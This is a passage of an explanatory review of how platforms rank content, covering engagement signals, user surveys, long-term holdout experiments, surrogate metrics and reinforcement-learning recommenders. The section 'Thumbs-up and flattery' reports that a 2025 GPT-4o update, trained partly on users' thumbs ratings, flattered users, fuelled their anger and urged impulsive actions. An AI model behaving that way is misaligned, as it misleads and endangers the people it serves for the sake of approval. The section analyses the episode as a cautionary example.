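The case for using engagement to infer what people want is stronger where they choose one thing at a time. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates what Netflix's recommendations add, using a model of the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles. Four of the six researchers work only for Netflix. The team checked the model against an experiment that randomly made some kinds of title more or less prominent. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did.

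| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Netflix's method ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The first two replacements would also narrow the range of titles people watch. Much of the benefit comes from matching titles to people. A user who is recommended a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51% of that difference to tastes the user already had, 7% to the effect of recommending any title to anyone, and 42% to recommendations working better on the people Netflix targeted. The 7% would be much larger if prominence alone drove viewing.

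Zielnicki and colleagues expect higher retention to reflect some benefit to customers, but they don't say how much users value the recommendations. Their model doesn't distinguish between the reasons a recommendation might work, such as saving someone time searching or simply catching their eye. They also cite many comparisons, on services including Google News, YouTube and Spotify, in which personalised recommendations led people to consume more than non-personalised ones.

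One study on their list also estimates consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer beyond its price. Robert Donnelly and colleagues used a large randomised experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, in which customers who saw personalised rankings searched and bought more than those who saw a list of bestsellers. Using a model of how people search, they estimated that personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, even though Wayfair's ranking gave some weight to profit. It is easier to infer what people want from buying a sofa than from engaging with a tweet, because the buyer pays for the sofa and has usually thought about it for longer. The estimate still relies on revealed preference, so a customer who regrets buying the sofa counts as satisfied.

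### When the survey is wrong

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, with good reason, because people describe themselves as they would like to be or say what they guess the researcher hopes to hear. This social desirability bias could account for some of the coins that young adults gave to reliable news, since few people want to tell a researcher that they prefer conspiracy theories. Kim and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having participants design a feed for an imaginary user. That removes the embarrassment, but it measures what people think someone else should read, which is not the same as what they want to read themselves.

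Social desirability is a weaker explanation for the Twitter results. People trying to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected attacks on both parties, but these participants still chose attacks on the opposing party.

The survey setting is also artificial. Each participant in the Twitter study judged about twenty tweets, including those they would normally have scrolled past, and some may have tired of the questions. The phrase "tweets like this one" could refer to the topic, the author or the tone. The judgements also depend on who makes them, since a partisan may see hostility where the author meant a joke. Milli and colleagues repeated their analysis using GPT-4 to label the tweet authors' emotions and hostility and found the same pattern, but a language model cannot check whether someone wants to see a tweet.

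Unlike academic researchers, platforms can put an item-level survey, a question about one specific post, to a random sample of users. This avoids relying on the small minority who produce most likes and comments. But the people who answer are not a random sample of those asked. Suppose Facebook asks 1,000 people about a post that 200 of them love and 800 find pointless. If 10% of the first group answer and 2% of the second, Facebook gets 20 favourable answers and 16 unfavourable ones, and a post that a fifth of people love appears to please more than half. Inverse-propensity weighting would correct this, as it does for clicks, by counting each favourable answer 10 times and each unfavourable one 50 times. But Facebook would have to know how the chance of answering depends on a person's opinion, and it doesn't know the opinions of people who didn't answer.

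## Using surveys and explicit feedback to rank content

Even if Facebook could correct perfectly for who answers its surveys, it would have answers about only a tiny fraction of the posts it ranks. Platforms therefore use models to predict the rest. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the 2024 workshop paper, says that predicting a survey answer takes the same technology as predicting whether someone will click.

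*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google, describes an early design from YouTube. The system's predictions are divided into engagement objectives, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction objectives, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. Likes are also recorded actions, so the satisfaction group mixes behaviour with stated preferences. The system multiplies the weighted predictions together, and engineers tune the weights by hand.

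A single network that predicts both watching and satisfaction can do badly when the two conflict. Zhao and colleagues' network therefore contains several sub-networks, and each prediction uses its own mixture of them. In a live test, this design raised time spent by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%, compared with 0.1% and 1.89% for a conventional network of the same size. The satisfaction predictions relied heavily on a few of the sub-networks, which suggests that predicting satisfaction takes somewhat different information from predicting watching.

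### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026 Meta described a newer system for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, called the User True Interest Survey model. Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" about one they have just seen. They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta weights the answers to correct for bias in who was asked and who replied.

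Meta turns each survey answer into a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict it. The model's main inputs are the large ranker's predictions about the same viewer and video, and Meta adds features describing the video and the viewer's behaviour and interests. Meta collects only thousands of answers a day, too few to train a large ranker from scratch, so the small model relies on what the large ranker has already learned from behaviour.

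Finally, Meta feeds the small model's output into the value function, which gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and demotes those with low predicted interest. Meta also uses the predictions during retrieval, because a ranker cannot boost a video that retrieval never found.

Meta compared the model with its older heuristics for identifying a person's true interests. Precision, the share of videos marked as matches that were matches according to the survey, rose from 48.3% with the heuristics to 63.2% with the model. Recall, the share of all true matches found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all videos classified correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

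Together these figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches. For every 1,000 videos, the results work out roughly as follows.

| | Old heuristics | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos marked as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Marked correctly | 178 | 260 |
| Marked wrongly | 191 | 151 |
| True matches missed | 215 | 133 |

A rule that rejected every video would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old heuristics, so the heuristics were a weak baseline. The new model still misses a third of true matches.

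In live tests with over 10 million users, Meta's model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, and cut low ratings by 6.84%. Meta also reports better retention, without giving a figure. Because Meta trained the model on survey ratings, the increase in high ratings mostly shows that its predictions are accurate for people who never saw the survey, which is useful because so few people answer it. The increase does not show whether watching a video that matched someone's interests was a good use of their time.

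### Asking whether people will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared that question with two others. One was whether the video was "worth your time". The other, which they wrote themselves, was how likely the person was to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They ran the three surveys separately under the same conditions in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025.

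They then tested whether each answer helped forecast whether the person would return the next day. A return meant watching more than a minimal number of recommended videos. The baseline forecast already used 28 days of the person's history and their activity on the survey day. The last column covers people with little history on the platform.

| Survey answer added to the forecast | Answers collected | Forecast accuracy | Accuracy, little history |
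|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. For people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return more than likes, shares or comments did.

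Five points is a large gain from one answer about one video, and some of it probably has little to do with the video. Someone about to quit the app may answer "unlikely" whatever they just watched. That answer improves the forecast, but it doesn't help the ranker choose what to show them instead. Ranking requires knowing how one person's answers would differ between videos, and forecasting who returns does not test this directly.

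To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict p, the probability of a favourable answer. They left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse. The prediction changes a video's existing score only when it is fairly confident:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed amount α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

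The table uses invented scores, with α = 0.06 and β = 0.8.

| Video | Existing score | p | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.064 | 0.936 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.970 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.060 | 1.010 |

The order reverses, from A, B, C to C, B, A. The boost is the same whether p is 0.77 or 0.99, while the demotion grows as p falls. Bakhshi and colleagues chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the predictions above it would be correct, but they aimed for only 60% below the lower threshold, which means about four in ten demotions would be mistakes.

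In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (± 0.026%). That is about one extra visit for every 3,300, and the true effect could be close to zero. Complaints changed more, with "not interested" feedback falling by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. Bakhshi and colleagues say the test does not establish any longer-run value to users.

They prefer their question because it predicts return visits, which is also the main objection to it. A company that chose its survey by that test would drop "worth your time", whose answers did not improve the forecast. The two questions overlap a good deal, with a correlation of 0.63 between people's average answers about the same kind of content, but where the answers differ, the ranking would follow the intention to return. Someone who expects to return tomorrow and regrets it would truthfully answer "very likely". The survey gives Meta a useful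 early estimate of retention for each item, but retention is itself only a proxy for satisfaction.

### How much a predicted answer adds

According to Cunningham and colleagues, one platform at the 2024 workshop said its predictions of people's survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for 4% of the variation in answers. If the predictions and answers both follow bell curves, a platform using the predictions to pick between two random posts has about a 56% chance of choosing the one the person would rate higher.

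Even weak predictions of people's answers can be useful, because a feed chooses from many posts. If it showed only the 1% with the highest predictions, people's actual answers would average about half a standard deviation higher for those posts than for the rest. A real feed gains less, because its ranking also depends on the other terms in the value function. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for over four years and co-wrote the workshop paper, told Hendrix that engagement terms still dominated ranking.

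A survey model may also do little more than repackage the engagement predictions. Suppose a model like Meta's had only two inputs and training produced this formula:

log-odds of a good answer = 0.2 + 2 × P(like) − 3 × P(skip)

A platform can use survey answers to fit a ranking score, such as 2 times the predicted likes minus 3 times the predicted skips. The survey then supplies only the weights in a weighted sum of engagement predictions. This is still useful, since companies have no settled way of choosing weights, and these come from what people say. But two videos with the same predicted likes and skips get the same score, even if viewers would be glad they had seen one and sorry they had seen the other.

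Meta's models also have information about the video itself, which should help to tell such videos apart, though it is unclear how much. Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers shared little information with any single engagement signal, and they rightly present this as evidence that the survey adds something new. But the more a person's answer depends on things that their engagement does not reveal, the harder it is for a model that relies on engagement predictions to predict that answer. A useful test would compare the survey model with the best reweighting of the engagement predictions alone, which is harder to beat than the old heuristics.

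These systems are also hard to judge from outside because companies use the word "satisfaction" loosely. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports a week-long test on a short-video platform in which the "user satisfaction metrics" were retention, time in the app, videos watched, and actions such as likes and comments. The metrics included no survey, even though one of the two systems targeted for improvement had been trained on survey answers.

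### Few answers, mostly from satisfied people

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey-trained system at Kuaishou. The app attaches a survey to about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click, so Kuaishou gets at most about one answer for every 10,000 views. If engineers mixed these answers into the behavioural data, they would have little effect on training.

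Li and colleagues use a small set of extra parameters that learns only from survey answers, so behavioural data cannot overwrite what it learns. They then train the main ranker to place videos that people called satisfying above videos that they did not. For this they use a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that AI companies use to train chatbots on human judgements. In a seven-day test on two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. Because this training changes the ranker itself, a list of weights would not show how much the survey counts, as is also the case with end-to-end models.

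Kuaishou asks its survey question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Li and colleagues reasonably want answers based on real viewing, but this leaves out videos people reject immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues included skipped videos in their sample.

People who answer surveys are unusually satisfied. Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that response rates and ratings rose together in a large Google survey. They trained one network to predict both the rating and the chance of a response, then gave more weight to answers from people unlikely to respond. This reduced prediction errors for those people without increasing them for others, and satisfaction rose in live tests.

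TikTok does much the same, according to *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024). One of the best predictors of whether someone will answer a survey is how many they have answered before. The satisfaction model predicts dislike, so Yu and colleagues measured how often it gave a higher score to a video the viewer disliked than to one they did not dislike. Among the quarter of people least likely to respond, weighting raised this figure from 71% to 85.5%.

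However, this check covers only reluctant people who eventually answered. For everyone else, the weights depend on the assumption that people who look alike in the company's data are equally likely to answer, regardless of what they thought of the video. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may answer at random.

### Choosing the question

Participants at the 2024 workshop had often seen small changes in wording change people's answers. For example, people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, most answers are 4 or 5, and "worth your time" is such an easy standard to meet that it barely separates good posts from excellent ones. To spread answers out, YouTube has used a scale from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding", with only one unfavourable option.

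A company can also choose the question to get the result it wants. Several platforms told the workshop that they had experimented with wording until the answers correlated with quality measures they already had. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can use an innocuous question to justify a controversial demotion. The demotion may still be a good one. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. But when a company selects a question because the answers agree with an existing policy, those answers are no longer independent evidence that users support the policy.

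TikTok uses two surveys. One asks whether the viewer liked the video, and the other asks whether it is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. The possible reasons include sexual, hateful, violent or uninteresting content. After TikTok added the predicted answers to its ranking, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. This is decent evidence that surveys can reduce unpleasant experiences, because reports and dislikes are partly independent of survey answers.

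There is less evidence that surveys bring people back. Several platforms at the workshop had found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others had not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Yu and colleagues later reported a 0.01% gain in long-term retention from a better version of TikTok's survey model. Like Meta's 0.030% gain in sessions, this could matter to a company with a billion users, but we can learn little from it about how any one user feels about the app.

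### Thumbs-up and flattery

Asking people directly can mislead even when many respond. ChatGPT users can give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI used those ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models. This kind of training scores the model's replies with several reward signals and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals' relative weights shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a value function shape a feed.

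OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. By its account, training on users' thumbs ratings, combined with several other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because the company changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

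Before the launch, users in small live tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went by the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The live tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the training had also rewarded. Tests of survey-based feeds have a similar weakness when they judge a model trained on survey answers by whether the survey answers improve.

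A random sample of users would have corrected for who chooses to press the thumbs, but it would not have solved this problem, because those users might have enjoyed the flattery just as much. People rate a reply soon after reading it, usually before they have acted on its advice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted during the withdrawal, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That requires finding out how people are doing weeks or months after the reply.

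## Measuring long-term effects with holdouts and short-term stand-ins

Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for a week or two, which is too soon to learn how people will feel about it months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities discussed this problem. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so waiting six months for each result is impractical.

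Return visits respond especially slowly. According to the participants, a change to a social feed's ranking takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a company sees only about 28% of it after two weeks.

### Holdouts

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of users who stay on an older or altered system for months or years. A lasting difference between them and everyone else comes from either the system or chance, and chance has little effect when the groups are large.

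Tests of chronological feeds show why it matters to run experiments for months. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In the three-month test around the 2020 election, time spent fell by an average of 20%, though the two tests may have differed in other ways. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological holdout saw 38% fewer tweets, which is strong evidence that Twitter's ranking makes people use Twitter more. It is weaker evidence about the effect of engagement predictions alone, because the ranking system also includes rules about quality.

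### When the first result has the wrong sign

A longer test can also reverse the result of a shorter one. In one holdout, Facebook switched off some of the rules that demote low-quality posts. The rules against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads, mattered most. The table gives this case and three others.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality rules | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
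| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a holdout after three months |
| Facebook sends only the most relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
| Google shows fewer search ads | Revenue down | Revenue up |

In each case, people seem to have adjusted slowly to the quality of what they were getting. Microsoft saw the same pattern when it deliberately worsened Bing's search results in a test. People had to refine their searches more to complete the same task, which would look like higher engagement in a simple count of searches, but they gradually came back less often.

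Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how people using Google search can become less inclined to interact with ads ("ads blindness") or more inclined to do so ("sightedness"). To isolate this learning, the researchers showed two groups different ads for weeks and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what people had learned.

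*Focus on the Long-Term* found that people's blindness to ads depends on the quality of the ads they have already seen or clicked. A 2022 blog post of the same name explains that extra ads raise revenue at first, but they are worse on average, so people gradually look at ads less and click on fewer. Google cut advertising on mobile devices by half because of this work.

Reversals like these are probably uncommon. Most workshop participants did not consider them a common concern, and thought that published work overstates them because they make interesting stories. Microsoft once searched its records and found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction. But effects often change size. A notification badge at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. Some effects of advertising on the radio service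 Pandora more than doubled between two months and a year.

The participants said reversals are more common for a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality or relevance signals. Short tests therefore seem safe for most launches but less reliable for some of the changes most likely to affect satisfaction. Nobody has a representative record of how effects develop, though, because companies rarely run long experiments and teams usually stop those with very large early effects.

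### The surrogate index

Few changes can have a two-year holdout, so companies try to predict long-term effects from surrogates, which are short-term measures that stand in for a long-term outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. Engineers also use surrogates as rewards when they train recommenders by reinforcement learning.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. One is historical and records people's short-term measures S, their earlier characteristics X and the long-term outcome Y. From it, a model learns the surrogate index, which is the average outcome for people with given measures and characteristics:

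μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The other set of data comes from a new experiment that ends too early to record Y. The analyst computes μ for everyone in the experiment and compares the groups:

estimated long-term effect = average μ in the treatment group − average μ in the control group

Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training programme in California. They learned the index from three sites and set aside the long-term results for a fourth, Riverside. Using only Riverside's first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they came close to the effect that researchers had measured over nine years.

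The method gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: once the analyst allows for X, nothing that influences the outcome also influences who gets the change. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: the change affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. Two people with the same S and X then have the same expected future, whichever group they are in.
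- Comparability: the relation between the surrogates and the outcome is the same in the historical data as in the new experiment.

Clickbait can break surrogacy. Suppose a news company wants to predict how many days people will visit its app in their sixth month, and its only surrogate is the number of articles they click on in the first two weeks. In the past, people read three-quarters of the articles they clicked on and abandoned the rest within seconds. They visited on 6 days that month, plus 0.4 days for each article read, so the company uses 6 + 0.3 × clicks as its index. It then tests clickbait headlines.

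| | Ordinary headlines | Clickbait headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Articles clicked | 20 | 22 |
| Articles read | 15 | 14 |
| Predicted days (6 + 0.3 × clicked) | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Actual days (6 + 0.4 × read) | 12.0 | 11.6 |

The index predicts a gain of 0.6 days, but the real effect is a loss of 0.4 days. Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a surrogate that normally goes with a better outcome, yet the outcome gets worse. Surrogacy fails here because 20 clicks lead to 15 articles read under the old headlines and about 13 under the new ones.

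An index based on articles read would have given the correct answer, −0.4. This is why adding more short-term measures makes surrogacy more plausible. But a company can't test whether surrogacy holds with these data because, as Athey and colleagues point out, that requires people for whom the analyst knows both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

### Why the assumptions fail on platforms

The surrogacy assumption is doubtful for almost any permanent change to a feed. The new ranking keeps affecting people after the test ends, and measures from the first two weeks can't capture all of that later effect.

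Historical data can mislead too. People with a lot of free time use an app heavily this week and are still using it in six months, so heavy use predicts later use even if pushing people to use the app more doesn't improve retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden cause like this breaks surrogacy even when a change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. The index then overestimates long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for such cases.

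Companies can also break comparability by acting on what they have learned. In an example from Sigerson and colleagues, which participants called "metric gaming", past experiments show that engagement at 7 days predicts engagement at 60 days, and a team starts sending notifications every 7 days. Engagement at 7 days rises, but the reasons it used to predict engagement at 60 days may no longer apply.

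A flawed prediction can still lead to the right decision. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test groups. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its average over 63 days. The prediction and the actual 63-day result led to the same conclusion (a gain, a loss or no detectable effect) about 95% of the time.

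That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no detectable effect, so concluding "no effect" every time would have been right 79% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days of data used to make the prediction. The results for launches are more informative. Using the prediction, 65% of the changes that qualified for launch in the longer test would have been launched. About a fifth of the changes selected using the prediction did not pass the longer test, but none were significantly harmful in it.

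Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing makes up for the missed launches. A company would need to run about 50% more experiments to find the same number of good changes, and two-week tests would let it run up to four times as many. This is a good argument for using short tests on ordinary changes to recommendations, but 63 days is too short to reveal a reversal like the one in Facebook's two-year holdout.

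The Netflix prediction used only early values of the outcome itself. Workshop participants generally found this simple approach hard to beat. They were sceptical of elaborate indices partly because managers stop trusting a number when nobody can explain why it moved.

### Learning from past experiments

Companies with many finished experiments can study which changes made users stay, instead of which users stayed. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this with 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. To predict a new experiment's effect on day 55, its method uses past experiments whose effects followed a similar path over the first 20 days. The paper reports clear signs that surrogacy and comparability fail in DoorDash's data, and its method requires neither assumption in its usual form. However, the method does require a large stock of long experiments,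 which few companies have.

The best short-term measure also depends on the size of the test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied 307 experiments on a recommender at Google and scored each candidate measure by

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here ρ is the correlation, across changes, between the true effect on the short-term measure and the true effect on the long-term outcome. The signal is how much the true effects on the short-term measure vary between experiments. The noise is the random error in a single experiment, which shrinks as the experiment grows. In the invented example below, the ratio of noise to signal in a small test is 0.25 for clicks and 8 for return visits.

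| | Clicks | Return visits |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Quality in a small test | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Quality in a test eight times as large | 0.49 | 0.64 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small test because the test can barely detect a change in return visits, even though return visits are much closer to what the company wants.

On the Google data, the best mixture of three measures had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single measure. If effects follow bell curves centred on zero, a measure with a quality of 0.30 gives the right direction about 60% of the time. Many of its mistakes will be on changes whose effects are too small to matter, but a team that tests thousands of changes with it will launch some that do harm.

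*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) applies similar reasoning at Netflix, where clicks are easier to move than plays but less valuable. From 15 past experiments, Chou estimates that a test with 5 million people per group should give clicks 52% of the weight and plays the rest. With 25 million people, plays should get about 90%, and below about 2 million, clicks should get all the weight. Judging by clicks alone would still have done better than judging by plays alone at every test size Netflix used, which supports using proxies.

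Chou's simulations also show a danger in relying only on a proxy such as clicks. When a change raises clicks but has no effect on the real goal, a larger test makes the company more likely to launch it by mistake, because the test detects the rise more reliably.

### Noise that two measures share

Past experiments can make a short-term measure look like a better predictor of long-term effects than it is. Suppose a company runs hundreds of tests of changes that do nothing. By chance, some treatment groups contain more enthusiastic users than their control groups, and enthusiastic users both click more and stay longer. Across the tests, more clicks will then be correlated with better retention, although no change affected either.

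Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show how this noise can hide clickbait. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. Across experiments,

observed covariance = true covariance + covariance of the noise

Suppose headline changes that raise clicks tend to lower retention, with a true covariance of −1, and noise adds +3 to the observed covariance. That makes it +2, so clicks look like a good proxy for retention. More experiments of the same size do not help, because the noise still adds +3. In experiments ten times as large, the noise adds only 0.3, so the observed covariance is −0.7, which has the correct sign.

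Bibaut and colleagues analyzed 96 comparisons at Netflix and found that the line relating short-term to long-term effects was about 50% steeper with a million people per experiment than with 15 million. Their correction, which estimates and subtracts the noise from differences between individual users, removed about 63% of the error. Another method randomly splits each experiment's users in half and compares the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other, because the halves share the real effect but not the chance differences.

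Netflix has used such methods to replace a metric with a new proxy. It chose the proxy after comparing launch rules on 123 past experiments and has since computed it for 257 experiments, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). The proxy's benefit applies to experiments like those 123. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a proxy learned from notification experiments could be very misleading for ranking experiments.

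### What return visits leave out

Even a perfect holdout shows only the effect on what the company measures, usually retention, and people may keep coming back out of habit rather than because they value the product. Cunningham adds that kinds of content critics often group together affect retention differently. Clickbait and spam tend to drive people away eventually, so companies that care about retention have a reason to remove them. Nudity, hate speech and partisan posts tend to bring people back, and users often express fairly positive attitudes towards them when platforms ask. A holdout that measures retention would therefore make such content look successful, even if it harmed people outside the platform.

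A company can also survey the people in a holdout about their well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If half the respondents were in each group, the survey could have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably very small, though the effect could still have been large for a few people. In a separate 2018 holdout test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%.

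Researchers can also measure how much people value the service. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used a Facebook holdout that had run for nine years, in which users saw no ads. The researchers offered people money to give up Facebook for a time, and found no significant difference between the amounts that users with and without ads would accept.

None of these comparisons measures how a ranking affects the people who make the posts, or users' friends. Members of a holdout are too few for publishers to cater to, so they see posts written to succeed in everyone else's feed. If a new ranking leads publishers to write angrier headlines, both groups see those headlines, and the difference between the groups understates the effect. A holdout can't detect a change in politics or the news business that affects both groups equally, however long it runs.

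## Ranking for long-term value with reinforcement learning

A holdout measures a ranking's long-term effects only after the company launches it. Reinforcement learning is meant to account for those effects when the system chooses what to show. It suits problems such as board games, where a good move may not help until much later. In a feed, the system chooses each item partly for what the person is likely to do afterwards.

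### Planning a sequence

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a YouTube system of this kind. It has five components:

- The state is what the system knows about the user at that moment. A neural network condenses the user's history into a list of numbers and updates it as the user watches more.
- The action is the video to show, out of millions.
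- The reward is a number for how the user responded, based on actions such as clicks and watch time. A video that the user ignores earns zero.
- The discount, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.
- The policy is the rule for choosing. It gives each video a probability that depends on the state.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

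return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose a viewer would watch a prank video for 6 minutes and the video after it for 10, or a cookery lesson for 4 minutes and the video after it for 15. With a discount factor of γ = 0, the system counts only the immediate reward and shows the prank. With γ = 0.9, the prank scores 6 + 9 = 15 and the lesson scores 4 + 13.5 = 17.5, so the system shows the lesson. The lesson scores higher whenever γ is above 0.4.

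Engineers choose both the discount factor γ and the period over which rewards count. Chen and colleagues sum rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so "long-term" in their system means roughly the rest of the day.

### Learning from another system's choices

Chen and colleagues use an algorithm called REINFORCE, which raises the probability of each chosen item in proportion to the return that followed. It assumes that the policy in training made those choices. YouTube's logs instead record the choices of earlier recommenders, so each update needs an importance weight:

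weight = π(video | state) / β(video | state)

Here π is the new policy's probability of showing the video and β is the old systems' probability. The ratio π/β is the same one used in off-policy evaluation, applied to training.

In a small simulation, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system shows the worst item 18% of the time and the best one 2% of the time. Without the weight, the new policy learns to pick each item with probability proportional to its reward times the old system's probability of showing it. It picks the items with rewards 5 and 6 most often, about 14% of the time each, and the best item less than 5% of the time. With the weight, it learns to pick the best item every time.

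YouTube could not log β, the probability that its mixture of old systems would show each video, because several recommenders were running at once and some made no random choices. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate β.

An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for every later choice in the sequence. If each ratio were 2, ten of them would give a weight of 1,024. Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current choice, which adds a little bias but makes the estimates much steadier. They also cap that ratio at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

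### Several videos at once

The YouTube system suggests a whole set of videos, so a video needs only to be somewhere in the set. If the system draws K times from the policy, the chance that a given video appears at least once is 1 − (1 − π)^K. Putting this in place of π in the training objective multiplies each update by its derivative:

multiplier = K × (1 − π)^(K − 1)

| Video's current probability, π | Multiplier when K = 16 |
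|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15.8 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.0005 |

Training therefore quickly raises the probability of an unlikely but rewarding video, then almost stops once the video is nearly sure to appear, which leaves room for others. Suppose there are two places to fill and ten items, one with a reward of 10, one with 9, and eight with 1. The ordinary correction puts nearly all the probability on the best item. With the top-K correction, the best two share it roughly 60 to 40, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

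The derivation assumes that a person responds to at most one video in the set and that a video's value does not depend on the others shown with it.

Chen and colleagues tested each change live on YouTube:

| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on partly random choices shown to 5% of users | +0.07% | not given |
| Adding the importance weight | no significant change | +0.53% |
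| Adding the top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

These gains cannot be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. Chen and colleagues took the extra videos in the second test as a sign of more enjoyment, but in the third test people watched fewer videos for longer, and that counted as an improvement too. The tests also give little evidence about planning ahead, because the old and new models in each test used the same reward over the same hours, so the gains came from better use of the logs.

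### SlateQ

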